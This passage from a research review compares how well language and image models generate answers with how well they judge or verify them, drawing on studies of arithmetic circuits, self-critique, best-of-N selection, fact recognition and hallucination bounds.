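Bertolazzi and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimates are approximate and that the circuits may be incomplete. This matters because they identified the circuits using only pairs that the models judged correctly, then used them to explain failures. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that this can be unreliable. Four circuits in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, reproduced 97% to 99.5% of its correct answers but only 11% to 42% of its errors on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right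 name. Their study did not test the arithmetic circuits. However, Bertolazzi and colleagues have better evidence than the circuits alone, because they intervened directly on the repeated errors that the models missed.

The biggest limitation is probably that the models had to give a verdict immediately. A model that first writes "5 + 8 = 13" turns the result from its late layers into text, which then enters at the lowest layer. A simple matching check in the lower or middle layers could then compare 13 with 16. Writing out the calculation should therefore have much the same effect as the researchers' intervention, provided that the model recalculates the sum instead of copying the number it was given.

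In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a check of this kind. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to combine given numbers into a target. Asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model writes several attempts and marks each as a failure or success, ending with 40 × 14 / 20 = 28. Attention heads, mostly in the first half of the layers, link the result the model has just written to the target in the prompt. When they disabled three of these heads, the model rejected correct solutions and kept searching.

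In a larger reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, disabling the corresponding heads had less effect. The model usually rejected a correct solution at first, then wrote "Wait" and corrected itself. A long chain of reasoning thus gives a model more than one chance to check. But both models had the target in the prompt, and Lee and colleagues expect many tasks to require checking against general knowledge instead.

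### Difficulty with the question itself

A model can also fail as a validator because the question is hard to process, even if it contains the information needed to answer. To judge a sentence, for example, it has to interpret the prompt, find the sentence, assess it and translate the assessment into a label such as "Yes" or "2". It doesn't have to do any of this when it continues a text.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) makes this argument about grammar. One way to test whether a model has learned that "The keys to the cabinet" takes a plural verb is to compare the probabilities it gives to "are" and "is" as the next word. Another is to quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. In six models, comparing probabilities generally worked as well as or better than asking. The less a prompt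 resembled plain continuation, the less the two methods agreed. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, added a prediction about size. They borrowed it from research on children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the question or can't keep all of it in mind. Infants of six to nine months, for instance, look at an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. If models are similar, extra demands should hurt the less capable ones most. For tasks scored as right or wrong, their measure is

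demand gap = log-odds of a right answer on the less demanding test − log-odds on the more demanding one

A model that is right 90% of the time on the first test and 60% on the second has a gap of log 9 − log 1.5, or about 1.8. If it improves to 95% and 90%, the gap falls to about 0.7.

Among 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models had a smaller gap on analogies, word prediction and grammar. The trend on trick questions was not statistically significant, and the gap changed little with size in the Pythia family of models. The gap also shrank as a single model received more training.

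Under this theory, judging can still be easier than producing. Hu and Frank consider choosing between given answers less demanding than producing one. When Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts, even models with 3 or 4 billion parameters learned to verify the facts before they could state them.

### Later tests of the size prediction

Later work on grammar mostly supports the prediction. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. For models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, comparing probabilities gave more accurate results than asking the model, but asking was more accurate for models with 70 billion or more.

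Both methods were accurate overall, but they often disagreed about which sentence was better, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25. If the disagreement arose only because the models had trouble with the question, it should largely disappear once they answer it well. Song and colleagues suggest that models may use different knowledge to produce sentences and to answer questions about them. This resembles the finding in arithmetic, although they did not look for circuits.

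*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) extended the comparison to 101 languages, testing whether verbs and participles agree with their subjects. In the seven languages with the most text online, the advantage of direct measurement over asking was 47 percentage points in the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) and 7 points in the largest (27 billion). In the versions further trained to follow instructions, it was 23 points in the smallest and 4 in the largest.

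Factors other than size also affected the gap. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters still had a gap of 22 points across all the languages, while in Gemma 4 with 31 billion, asking was 6 points more accurate than direct measurement. Asking came out ahead only because the direct score fell further during instruction training, from 85.6% to 76.1%, while the score when asked fell from 84.4% to 82.3%.

### What each explanation predicts

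The demands of the question cannot explain why the arithmetic models missed repeated errors. Qwen-2.5-Math judged 99% of the pairs correctly when only the equation was wrong, so it understood the question and could use the labels. When the wrong number was repeated, the question and labels stayed the same, but the model's score fell to 3%.

They may explain some of the other failures. Phi-3 averaged 89.5% on wrong equations, but the standard deviation of 26.8 points across the eight wordings of the problem implies that it scored only about 20% on one wording and close to 100% on the rest. The calculations were equally easy in all eight, so something about that wording must have caused the low score.

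The two explanations lead to different predictions for larger models. If models struggle because the question is hard to understand, the gap should shrink as models grow, whatever kind of error they have to find, and simpler questions should help small models most. If the model calculates the result too late to use it in the check, a larger model could still miss repeated errors when it has to answer at once, unless it calculates earlier or checks later. In that case, having the model write out the calculation should help more than rewording the question.

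*UQ* (2025) reports that from OpenAI's o3-mini to the stronger o3, accuracy in validating other models' answers to hard questions rose faster than accuracy in answering them. This result is consistent with both explanations, because these are reasoning models, which don't have to give a verdict immediately. A better test would show models of several sizes from one family solutions with a repeated error and require an immediate verdict. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

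## Making and understanding compared with people

People also misapply concepts and overlook their own mistakes, so a gap between producing and judging does not by itself make models unusual. The potemkin benchmark had no human scores, so it could not show whether they are. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) did compare models with people.

"The Generative AI Paradox" starts from the physicist Richard Feynman's remark "What I cannot create, I do not understand" and suggests that models may create what they do not understand. A person usually has to understand a subject before producing expert work in it. But developers train a model directly to reproduce what experts have written or drawn, which rewards understanding only where it helps the model reproduce that work. A model might therefore write a good story and still fail simple questions about it.

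The formal version of the hypothesis compares a person and a model that are equally good at producing answers for a task t:

if g(person, t) = g(model, t), then u(person, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here g measures how well the person or the model produces answers, u measures how well each understands those answers, and ε is the smallest difference that counts as large. The person should understand the answers clearly better than the model does.

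### Selective and interrogative evaluation

West and colleagues measured understanding in two ways. In selective evaluation, the model answers a question freely, then is asked to pick the right answer to the same question from a list. In interrogative evaluation, it writes something and then answers questions about what it wrote. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs before they build a house. When asked how many designs the friends sketched, it replied that the story mentions only one.

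The selective test used 13 language datasets covering dialogue, summarisation, reading comprehension, common sense, and whether one statement supports another. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the summer of 2023, with 500 examples per task, and paid crowd workers to judge whether the free-form answers were acceptable.

On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. Both models did so on 7. The workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones, typically because GPT-4's were longer, more elegant or more informative.

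The comparison somewhat favours people. The "human" written answers are the reference answers that came with the datasets, so one group of people wrote the answers and another chose between them. On the language tasks, the human score for choosing is also based on the majority vote of three workers whom the researchers had selected for careful work, while each model had one vote. If each worker independently picks the right one of two options 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time.

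The interrogative test used three of the datasets. In one task, the model wrote a news article from a summary and then had to pick that summary out of a list. Workers answered the same questions about the model's text and were consistently more accurate. But the hypothesis is about how well people understand their *own* writing, and West and colleagues assumed people would be near-perfect at this without testing it.

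The researchers also wrote questions by hand to show how GPT-4 fails, but some of the answers they marked wrong are debatable. In a story about a treasure hunt, a character named Sara "constantly discouraged their dangerous adventures". GPT-4 said she discouraged the treasure hunt, and the researchers marked this wrong because the story doesn't say so explicitly.

### Harder alternatives

A model's accuracy in choosing the right answer depends on the alternatives. In the summarisation task, the easy alternatives were summaries of unrelated articles, and GPT-4 chose correctly 100% of the time. For the hard alternatives, the researchers swapped up to two names or other details in the source text and had GPT-4 summarise the altered version. These read like good summaries but contained subtle errors. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 19%, while people stayed accurate.

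With four options, guessing would give 25%, so GPT-4 did worse than guessing and must have favored the faulty summaries. GPT-4 had written all three of them, while a person had written the correct one, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from a preference for its own style rather than a failure to notice the errors. The drop was much smaller on a dialogue task, the only other language dataset for which the researchers made hard alternatives.

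The image tests showed a similar drop. OpenCLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, had to choose which of two pictures matched a caption. It was right 100% of the time when the wrong picture belonged to another caption, but about 69% of the time when the wrong picture was a slightly faulty attempt at the same caption. Guessing would score 50%. People scored between 86% and 100% on these harder pairs.

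### Worse than people, but better than its own output

A model can fit the hypothesis and still judge better than it generates, because the hypothesis compares the model with people. Suppose a person and two models all write an acceptable answer 70% of the time:

| | Writes an acceptable answer | Picks the right answer from four |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 70% | 95% |
| Model A | 70% | 85% |
| Model B | 70% | 60% |

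If ε is 5 percentage points, both models fit the hypothesis, because Model A trails the person by 10 points at choosing and Model B trails by 35. But only Model B is worse at choosing than at writing, since Model A scores higher at choosing even after correction for chance (0.80 for choosing, 0.70 for writing).

West and colleagues also write, more loosely, that models "seem to acquire generation abilities more effectively than understanding". That sounds like Model B, but a Model A could equally produce a result that fits the formal hypothesis.

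The paper's own appendix contains a case that looks like Model A. GPT-4 had to write text under precise constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. It was often better at judging whether its text met the constraints than at meeting them.

The image results are harder to interpret. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, generated pictures for captions from four collections. OpenCLIP and people then chose between a picture that matched the caption and one that didn't. The table gives the results as percentages.

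| Captions | Midjourney draws a match | OpenCLIP picks the match | People pick the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.0 | 81.7 | 92.9 |
| PaintSkill | 80.4 | 85.3 | 99.3 |
| T2ICompBench | 71.2 | 84.5 | 97.0 |
| DrawBench | 62.6 | 84.5 | 100.0 |

OpenCLIP scores lower than people on all four collections, as the hypothesis predicts, but higher than Midjourney on three of them. That doesn't show that judging was easier, because OpenCLIP chose between two pictures and could be right by guessing. After correction for chance, it scores between 0.63 and 0.71 and is ahead of Midjourney only on DrawBench. Midjourney also had four attempts at each caption, and one good picture was enough. If the attempts were independent, a generator that succeeds on 38% of single attempts would produce at least one good picture 85% of the time.

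### Two models or one

Midjourney and OpenCLIP are also separate systems from different developers, which West and colleagues say their hypothesis allows. They used dedicated models for judging because image generators are worse at it, so the pairing, if anything, makes machine understanding look better than it would for a generator alone.

Comparing Midjourney's pictures with OpenCLIP's ability to interpret pictures can support the claim that in 2023 the available tools for making pictures were further along, relative to people, than the tools for interpreting them. It cannot show that any model makes things it doesn't understand, because OpenCLIP's mistakes are not evidence of what Midjourney has learned. For example, OpenCLIP may pick the wrong picture for "a sheep to the left of a lamp" even if Midjourney has learned what those words mean. The language tests don't have this problem, because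 GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did both jobs.

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, make this objection and test single image models instead. Their models are three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Such a model learns to remove noise from pictures with a caption as a guide, and it draws by starting from pure noise. The same skill can be used to choose a caption:

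1. Take a picture and add a known amount of noise.
2. Have the model predict the noise once for each candidate caption.
3. Choose the caption that gives the smallest error, averaged over different amounts of noise.

If a picture shows a parking meter to the left of a teddy bear, a caption that says "left of" should help the model more than one that says "right of".

Each version drew four pictures per caption, and three people checked them. They accepted 32% of the oldest version's pictures and 69% of the newest version's. Each version then had to match its own accepted pictures to the right captions. The better a version drew a kind of scene, the better it tended to recognise it, with a correlation of 0.77. The versions also matched the accepted pictures more accurately than the full set, so they were not simply recovering the caption behind each picture.

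This ability carried over poorly to other pictures. On images from the other two versions, the newest model's accuracy fell by as much as 38 points for scenes with two objects. It averaged 39% on existing benchmarks, compared with 43% for earlier versions, even though it draws better. Part of the problem was how the researchers extracted its answers. On one benchmark, its accuracy rose from 63% to 98% after they used a small share of the data to learn which noise levels to rely on.

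### Models that both draw and interpret pictures

Newer systems called unified multimodal models can read text, draw pictures and answer questions about pictures, so they can be tested directly on their own drawings. In *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six such models draw pictures from prompts that ranged from "a cat" to "ice at 60 °C", then asked each model whether its picture matched the prompt. The models answered "no" for up to 58% of their own pictures, and "no" tended to be more common for harder prompts.

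Han and colleagues had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, check the rejected pictures to find out whether the drawing or the judgment was at fault. Its judgments matched more than half of each model's rejections, and in some cases all of them. The researchers conclude that the gap comes mainly from weak drawing rather than misjudgment.

That conclusion covers only the pictures the models rejected. The models may also have approved bad ones, and Han and colleagues' next experiment suggests that they did. The researchers trained the models on pictures the models had judged to match, which improved drawing by up to 20%. Afterwards, the models were also better at spotting mismatched pictures they had previously accepted.

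A model's judgment of its own pictures can be useful without further training. *MODUS* (2026) describes a model that draws several candidates, tries to locate the requested objects in each, and keeps the picture where it is most confident it has found them. The examples in the paper match their prompts better as a result.

Other tests compare a model's drawings with its written answers, without asking it to judge its own pictures. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 646 questions that a model can answer in words or with a new picture. One shows three ducks and two birds and asks the model to swap the numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and the open model Bagel.

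| | Gemini, in words | Gemini, as a picture | Bagel, in words | Bagel, as a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 94.6 | 62.6 | 88.2 | 58.5 |
| Counting | 19.0 | 1.0 | 17.0 | 8.4 |
| Following instructions | 73.4 | 77.7 | 59.2 | 75.7 |
| Reasoning | 61.3 | 30.5 | 35.7 | 5.4 |

Words usually won, but pictures won for both models on instructions, many of which asked for edits to an image. The comparison partly reflects how hard it is to draw. A model that knows who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* needs only the name to answer in words, but has to produce a recognisable face to answer with a picture. (The paper also lists OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 as a unified model, but its sample answers combine that model's pictures with text from GPT-5-mini, so this may again be a pair of models.)

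Even a single model may have more than one store of knowledge. Wang, Chen and colleagues also trained three open models on false captions, such as "apple" for a banana, either from picture to text or from text to picture. The training mostly affected only the direction in which it was done. One of the models, Bagel, learned to name the pictures wrongly but still drew almost as before. This resembles the finding that small language models use partly different circuits to add numbers and to check sums, although the evidence from the caption experiment comes from about 100 taught associations, not from the models' internal workings.

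A model can also draw things that it can't describe accurately. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models reproduce famous film artwork almost perfectly but get crucial details wrong when they describe it from memory. The same happened with models trained for the study on artificial images and text. This is probably the closest match to the idea that a model can create what it doesn't understand. However, the models described the artwork without seeing it, and they might easily recognise the same details if they saw them.

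*Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Zekas and colleagues, 2026) also found mismatches in both directions when it compared what models draw with what they recognise, using more than 31,000 facts about 2,000 photographs. OmniGen drew details that it failed to recognise in the photograph, while Bagel recognised spatial relations that it failed to draw. Skill at either task did little to predict whether a model's drawings and answers agreed on the same facts. Building both abilities into one model has not removed the difference. *What Generation Knows* (October 2026) still describes "persistent capability gaps" between them.

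### Models that reject their own historical imitations

Recent evidence from text suggests that models are better at judging than at writing. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can write as if they lived between 1831 and 1930, using 866 questions based on 187 texts from the period. One question is what can be affirmed about the fate of the soul after death, and the answer should be one that could have appeared in *The Theosophical Forum*, a New York religious periodical, in 1903.

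The researchers used Claude models to judge the answers. On simpler questions, an answer passed if the judge found it at least as good as the genuine one. On the rest, the judge compared the answer with genuine passages and several wrong ones, and its place among them determined a score between 0 and 1. The researchers set the scale so that a genuine passage would average 0.9.

They then showed each model its own answers that had scored below 0.5, each paired with the genuine answer, and asked it to choose between the two. Every reasoning model rejected its own answer more often than the 50% expected by chance, with accuracy between 71% and 84%. Corrected for chance, these scores range from 0.42 to 0.68.

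Underwood and colleagues point out that this conflicts with West and colleagues' statement that models acquire generation more effectively than understanding. They suggest that imitating the past may be an unusual task that is much easier to criticise than to do, or that reasoning models may have changed the balance between the two abilities. They think their comparison of models gives a hint of this second explanation.

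Some evidence supports the first explanation. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 out of 100 on knowledge and inference, but only 71.4 on writing passages and dialogue to fit a period. Its prose also still sounds like a language model's, and a classifier trained to separate authentic period text from imitations gave it 23.7 out of 100 for authenticity. A model might therefore reject its own answer because it detects modern prose, without identifying what is wrong with the content.

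In an informal test, Claude Opus 5 had to find two impostors among four sentences about sleeves, supposedly from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s, and it gave detailed reasons. It correctly identified one sentence as machine-written, explaining that a real fashion writer would have named a fabric or a type of sleeve. Underwood and colleagues call such explanations "slightly theatrical", and a plausible explanation may not describe how the model reached its verdict.

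The design also limits what the 71% to 84% can show about how the two abilities compare. The test contains only answers that had already failed, so even random guessing would score higher than the generator did on those questions. The model also always had a genuine passage to compare with. In earlier work, Underwood and colleagues found that people could tell real passages from imitations side by side, but could not necessarily rate a passage on its own. A model reviewing its own draft usually faces the harder task of judging a passage on its own.

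*Chronologic* has no human scores either, and it advises caution with any future ones, since people rarely have to write like a Victorian engineer. Its result challenges the looser claim that models generate better than they understand, but not the formal hypothesis, which compares models with people. A reasoning model could reject 84% of its own failures and still do worse at this than a historian who writes equally good imitations.

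Running reasoning models on West and colleagues' 13 datasets would help separate the two explanations. If those models chose answers as well as people do, the change in models would be a better explanation than the unusual task. If they still trailed people, historical writing would look like the exception, at least for the comparison in the original hypothesis.

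## Tasks where judging is more reliable than generating

People usually claim that language models judge answers better than they produce them. Reasoning models judged better than they produced when they rejected their own failed historical imitations, and developers depend on this ability whenever they have a model write several answers and keep the one it rates highest. Testing the claim requires a way to compare scores for producing answers with scores for judging them.

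### One scale for both abilities

Correcting yes-or-no verdicts for chance makes judging scores easier to compare with generating scores, but the corrected score still depends on which answers the model judges. Wrong answers from a strong model are usually harder to spot than those from a weak one. A model that can't tell right from wrong answers to the same question can also score well by recognising hard questions, since most answers to them are wrong.

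Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, avoided these problems by using best-of-N, in which the model wrote N answers to the same question and kept the one it judged best. The researchers then compared the quality of the chosen answer with that of a single answer, so both scores measured answer quality.

They mostly used N = 2. If answers are simply right or wrong, the choice matters only when one of the two is right and the other wrong. Let θ be the share of answers that are right, and d the share of such mixed pairs in which the model picks the right one. If the two answers are independent, a mixed pair comes up with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so

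accuracy after choosing = θ² + 2θ(1 − θ)d

gain over a single answer = θ(1 − θ)(2d − 1)

A model that is right half the time gains 15 percentage points in accuracy if it picks the right answer from 80% of pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer. With the same skill at picking, a model that is right 95% of the time gains less than 3 points, because its pairs rarely include a wrong answer.

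The gain is positive whenever d is above 1/2, so a positive gain shows that the model judges better than chance, but not that it judges more accurately than it answers.

### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained five models of increasing capability both to do a task and to critique the results. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique gives the correct setting, a video game.

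They compared three scores:

- **Generating:** the average quality of one answer.
- **Discriminating:** the quality of the better of two answers according to the model, which estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw.
- **Critiquing:** the quality of the better of two answers according to the model's critiques. The model names a flaw in each answer, and a person decides whether the flaw is real and how serious it is.

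They also used four artificial tasks, in which a program checked the answers and critiques. Choosing by either method generally beat a single answer, except where a model could not do the task at all. Which method worked better depended on the task:

| Task | What a critique has to name | Better way to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | A real flaw | Discriminating |
| Finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula | A part of the formula that is not satisfied | Discriminating |
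| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critiquing |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Critiquing |
| Answering exam questions about a text | A wrong answer and the right one | Critiquing |

Critiquing had an advantage because the person or program threw out false critiques, so a model wasn't penalized for guessing wrong about a flaw. Saunders and colleagues suspect that critiquing would fall behind on the last three tasks too if the model had to check its own critiques, but they didn't test this.

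On summaries, models were better at discriminating than at critiquing, and this gap stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. On most of the artificial tasks, the gap may have narrowed somewhat as models improved. On the exam questions, discriminating improved more than critiquing, probably because the critiques were already close to perfect.

Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express. A further test without human help supports this. The largest model had to tell honest summaries from ones that people had written to mislead. Its choices improved when it wrote and rated more critiques, but were never as good as those based on its direct estimate of whether a summary had a flaw.

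That doesn't necessarily mean the model found a flaw and failed to mention it. As the researchers point out, a model could recognise a writer's style and have learned that this writer's summaries tend to be poor. It would then be right to distrust the summary even with no particular flaw to report.

The critiques still helped people find flaws. The researchers asked people to list as many flaws in each summary as they could. The writer of each misleading summary had planted a flaw in it, and people listed that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they also saw the model's critiques.

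### A contrary result

In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found no reliable advantage for judging. They tested 14 models, from Meta's small LLaMA-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, on school mathematics, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and open-ended instructions. Each model wrote several answers, then saw them together and picked the best. The researchers compared that pick with one chosen at random from the same answers.

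The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models, first when the answer was picked at random and then when the model picked it. On misconceptions, an answer also had to be informative to count as correct.

| Model | Mathematics | Trivia | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
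| LLaMA-3 70B Instruct | 92.2 → 92.8 | 64.2 → 65.3 | 56.2 → 55.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.3 → 76.4 | 67.1 → 69.2 | 65.7 → 66.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 |

In 54 of 56 tests, the model's picks were not significantly better than random ones. More worked examples and written-out reasoning made little difference.

Choosing rarely helped the models in these results, but this doesn't mean that they judged worse than they answered. GPT-4 Turbo already got 93.6% of the mathematics problems right, so even a perfect judge could have added only 6.4 points. The researchers also sampled answers to which the model assigned high probability. If all the sampled answers to a trivia question are the same, choosing between them gains nothing, however well the model judges.

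The scoring also worked slightly against the models. When a model didn't name one of the options, Jiang and colleagues gave it the score of the worst answer on the list. They call this lenient because an invalid answer would normally score zero, but picking an option at random would score higher on average. Usually fewer than 5% of replies were invalid, so this can't explain the largest losses.

One model, LLaMA-2 7B, also distorts the average for trivia, which was −1.0 points but would be +0.2 without it. The strongest models gained slightly on nearly every task, and Jiang and colleagues think weaker models may be poor judges.

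The models picked better when the wrong answers were easier to recognise. For trivia, the researchers replaced each wrong answer with the correct answer to a different question, such as a place name where the question asked for a person. The models' picks were then much better than random picks. In mathematics, multiplying or dividing the wrong answers by 100 also helped.

Flan-T5 XXL and Flan-UL2, which were trained differently, partly by filling gaps in text, did better without such changes. Their picks on trivia beat random ones by 5.8 and 4.2 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that learning to continue text favours generating over judging. This remains a guess, because there are only two such models and their training data also differs from that of the others.

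Training on the task probably explains more of the difference between these results and those of Saunders and colleagues. Saunders and colleagues trained their models to find flaws using thousands of examples, while Jiang and colleagues prompted existing models.

### Hard questions and stronger validators

*UQ* tested newer reasoning models on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. From OpenAI's o3-mini to o4-mini to o3, accuracy in judging other models' answers rose faster than accuracy in answering the questions. The strongest of the three, o3, answered 20% of the questions correctly and judged 65% of other models' answers correctly.

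The figure of 65% is hard to interpret by itself. Since o3 answered more questions correctly than the other two, at least 80% of their answers were wrong, and a validator that rejected everything would have scored at least 80%. The paper's detailed results, which cover 500 answers of which about 65 were right, allow a better comparison. The last three columns are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that *UQ* reports.

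| Validator | Accuracy | Right answers approved | Wrong answers rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, simple prompt | 24.0% | 97% | 13% | 0.10 |
| o3, simple prompt | 58.1% | 78% | 55% | 0.34 |
| o3, majority of three detailed checks | 72.6% | 65% | 74% | 0.38 |
| o3, three-stage check | 81.7% | 34% | 89% | 0.23 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both approving after three stages | 85.4% | 25% | 94% | 0.19 |
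| Rejecting everything | 87.0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |

With the same simple prompt, J rose from 0.10 for o3-mini to 0.34 for o3, so o3 was better at telling right answers from wrong ones and did not just reject more answers.

The three-stage check tests whether the answer fits the question, whether its facts and logic hold up, and whether it is correct. An answer must pass every repetition of every stage. This raises accuracy but lowers J, because the check rejects most of the right answers. A strict validator can still be useful, because a person would have far fewer wrong answers to read. When o3 and Gemini both had to approve an answer, 40% of the approved answers were right, compared with 13% of all answers.

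The trend was noisier when the researchers added two more models. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3 but judged answers less well with a basic prompt. The model that answers best therefore isn't necessarily the best judge.

*UQ* then applied the three-stage check to answers to unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Answers to 144 questions passed. When the paper appeared, people had reviewed the answers to 91 of these questions and found correct ones for only ten. Many of the wrong answers cited works that don't exist, and the check had missed this.

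### Recognising and recalling facts

Some of the best evidence that models learn to judge facts before they learn to generate them comes from an experiment in which Davidson and colleagues taught 150 invented facts to eight open models from four families. One of the facts was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Because the facts were invented, the researchers knew exactly how often each model had seen them. The models learned each fact from ten differently worded statements and never saw the test questions during training.

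After each pass through the statements, a model had to name the cure, accept the correct one and reject a wrong one. The researchers asked each yes-or-no question twice, once about whether the answer was correct and once about whether it was incorrect, so always answering yes didn't help.

All eight models learned to judge accurately before they learned to answer accurately. At some points, a model judged well above chance but could state hardly any of the facts. The loss, the measure of error that developers watch during training, did not reveal this gap, because it could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

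The models also lost the ability to state the facts sooner than the ability to recognise them. When training continued on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, accuracy in stating the facts collapsed. Accuracy in recognising them fell more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher point in larger models. Similarly, people can recognise a name in a list when they can't recall it.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in frontier models, using real facts from 2002 to 2024. The facts were closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which many sources report; scores of NBA basketball games, which fewer report; and winning lottery numbers, which hardly anyone writes about after the draw. The false versions were close to the truth, with index values off by up to 2%, for example, and basketball scores by up to ten points.

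For NBA games around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, and Alice is right. If GPT-5.4 is asked for the score, it has an even chance of getting it right. If it is asked about each proposal separately, and the two verdicts are independent, it would accept only Alice's in 70% of cases and only Bob's in 2.4%. In the remaining cases it would accept both or neither, and the user would at least know that the model can't settle the dispute.

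Averaged over all three subjects, however, the advantage of judging disappears after correction for chance. The paper's tables compare accuracy in stating facts with uncorrected accuracy in judging them:

| Model | Facts stated correctly | Correct verdicts | Verdicts, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | −0.22 |
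| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 0.34 |

Davidson and colleagues report that models judge facts more accurately than they state them, and that this gap widens in smaller models. The widening is mostly due to guessing, because as a model's knowledge runs out, its accuracy falls towards zero when stating facts but only towards 50% when judging them. After correction for guessing, five of the six models score about equally well on both tasks. The exception, GPT-5.4 nano, often declined to state a fact but never declined to judge one, even though its judgments were less accurate than guessing.

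After the correction, GPT-5.4 still scores higher for judging than for stating on the NBA games around 2013 (0.68 against 0.50). This fits the researchers' explanation that judging has an advantage when a model has seen a fact often enough to recognise it but not often enough to recall it. Since the average gap is close to zero, judging must score slightly lower than stating on some of the other facts.

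Letting the models reason for longer hardly changed how many facts they could state, which makes sense because a model can't work out an old basketball score by reasoning. GPT-5.4 accepted more of the true statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer of the false ones (61%, down from 64%), so the main effect was to make it accept more statements, whether true or false.

### A lower limit on generated errors

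*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains mathematically why a model that can't tell valid answers from errors must generate errors. It builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which showed that models that predict text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions.

The argument divides the plausible answers into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assumes that the training data contain only valid answers. It then turns the generator into a classifier, which calls an answer valid if the generator gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Half of the classifier's test items are valid answers from the training data, and the other half are errors picked at random. The result is

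generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassified items − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small if a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The term δ compares the total probability that the model gives to answers above the threshold with the share of the training data that those answers make up. It is small if the model has learned to match its data.

The proof looks at the two kinds of mistake the classifier can make:

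1. It may accept an error. The generator must then produce that error with a probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier accepts a tenth of all errors, the generator produces one of them at least a tenth of the time.
2. It may reject a valid answer. If the rejected answers make up a tenth of the data and δ is small, about a tenth of the generator's probability lies below the threshold. Valid answers can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, so the rest goes to errors.

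The factor of 2 arises because valid answers and errors each make up only half of the test.

A model that must name someone's birthday but has no information about it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and is wrong on the half of the test where the date is correct. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also how often the model would guess wrong.

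The formula also implies that a model that rarely generates errors contains a good classifier, provided the two correction terms are small. But this classifier uses the probabilities the model gives to answers, not its reply to a yes-or-no question. The small arithmetic models always predicted the right sum but still missed most repeated errors when asked for a verdict. Comparing the probabilities they gave to 13 and 16 after "5 + 8 =" would have shown that 16 was wrong. The errors the classifier has to reject are also random, and random errors are often easier to reject than the plausible ones a model writes itself.

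### Generating without identifying the rule

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) seems to support the opposite conclusion, because it shows that it is sometimes possible to produce valid items without ever identifying the property that makes them valid.

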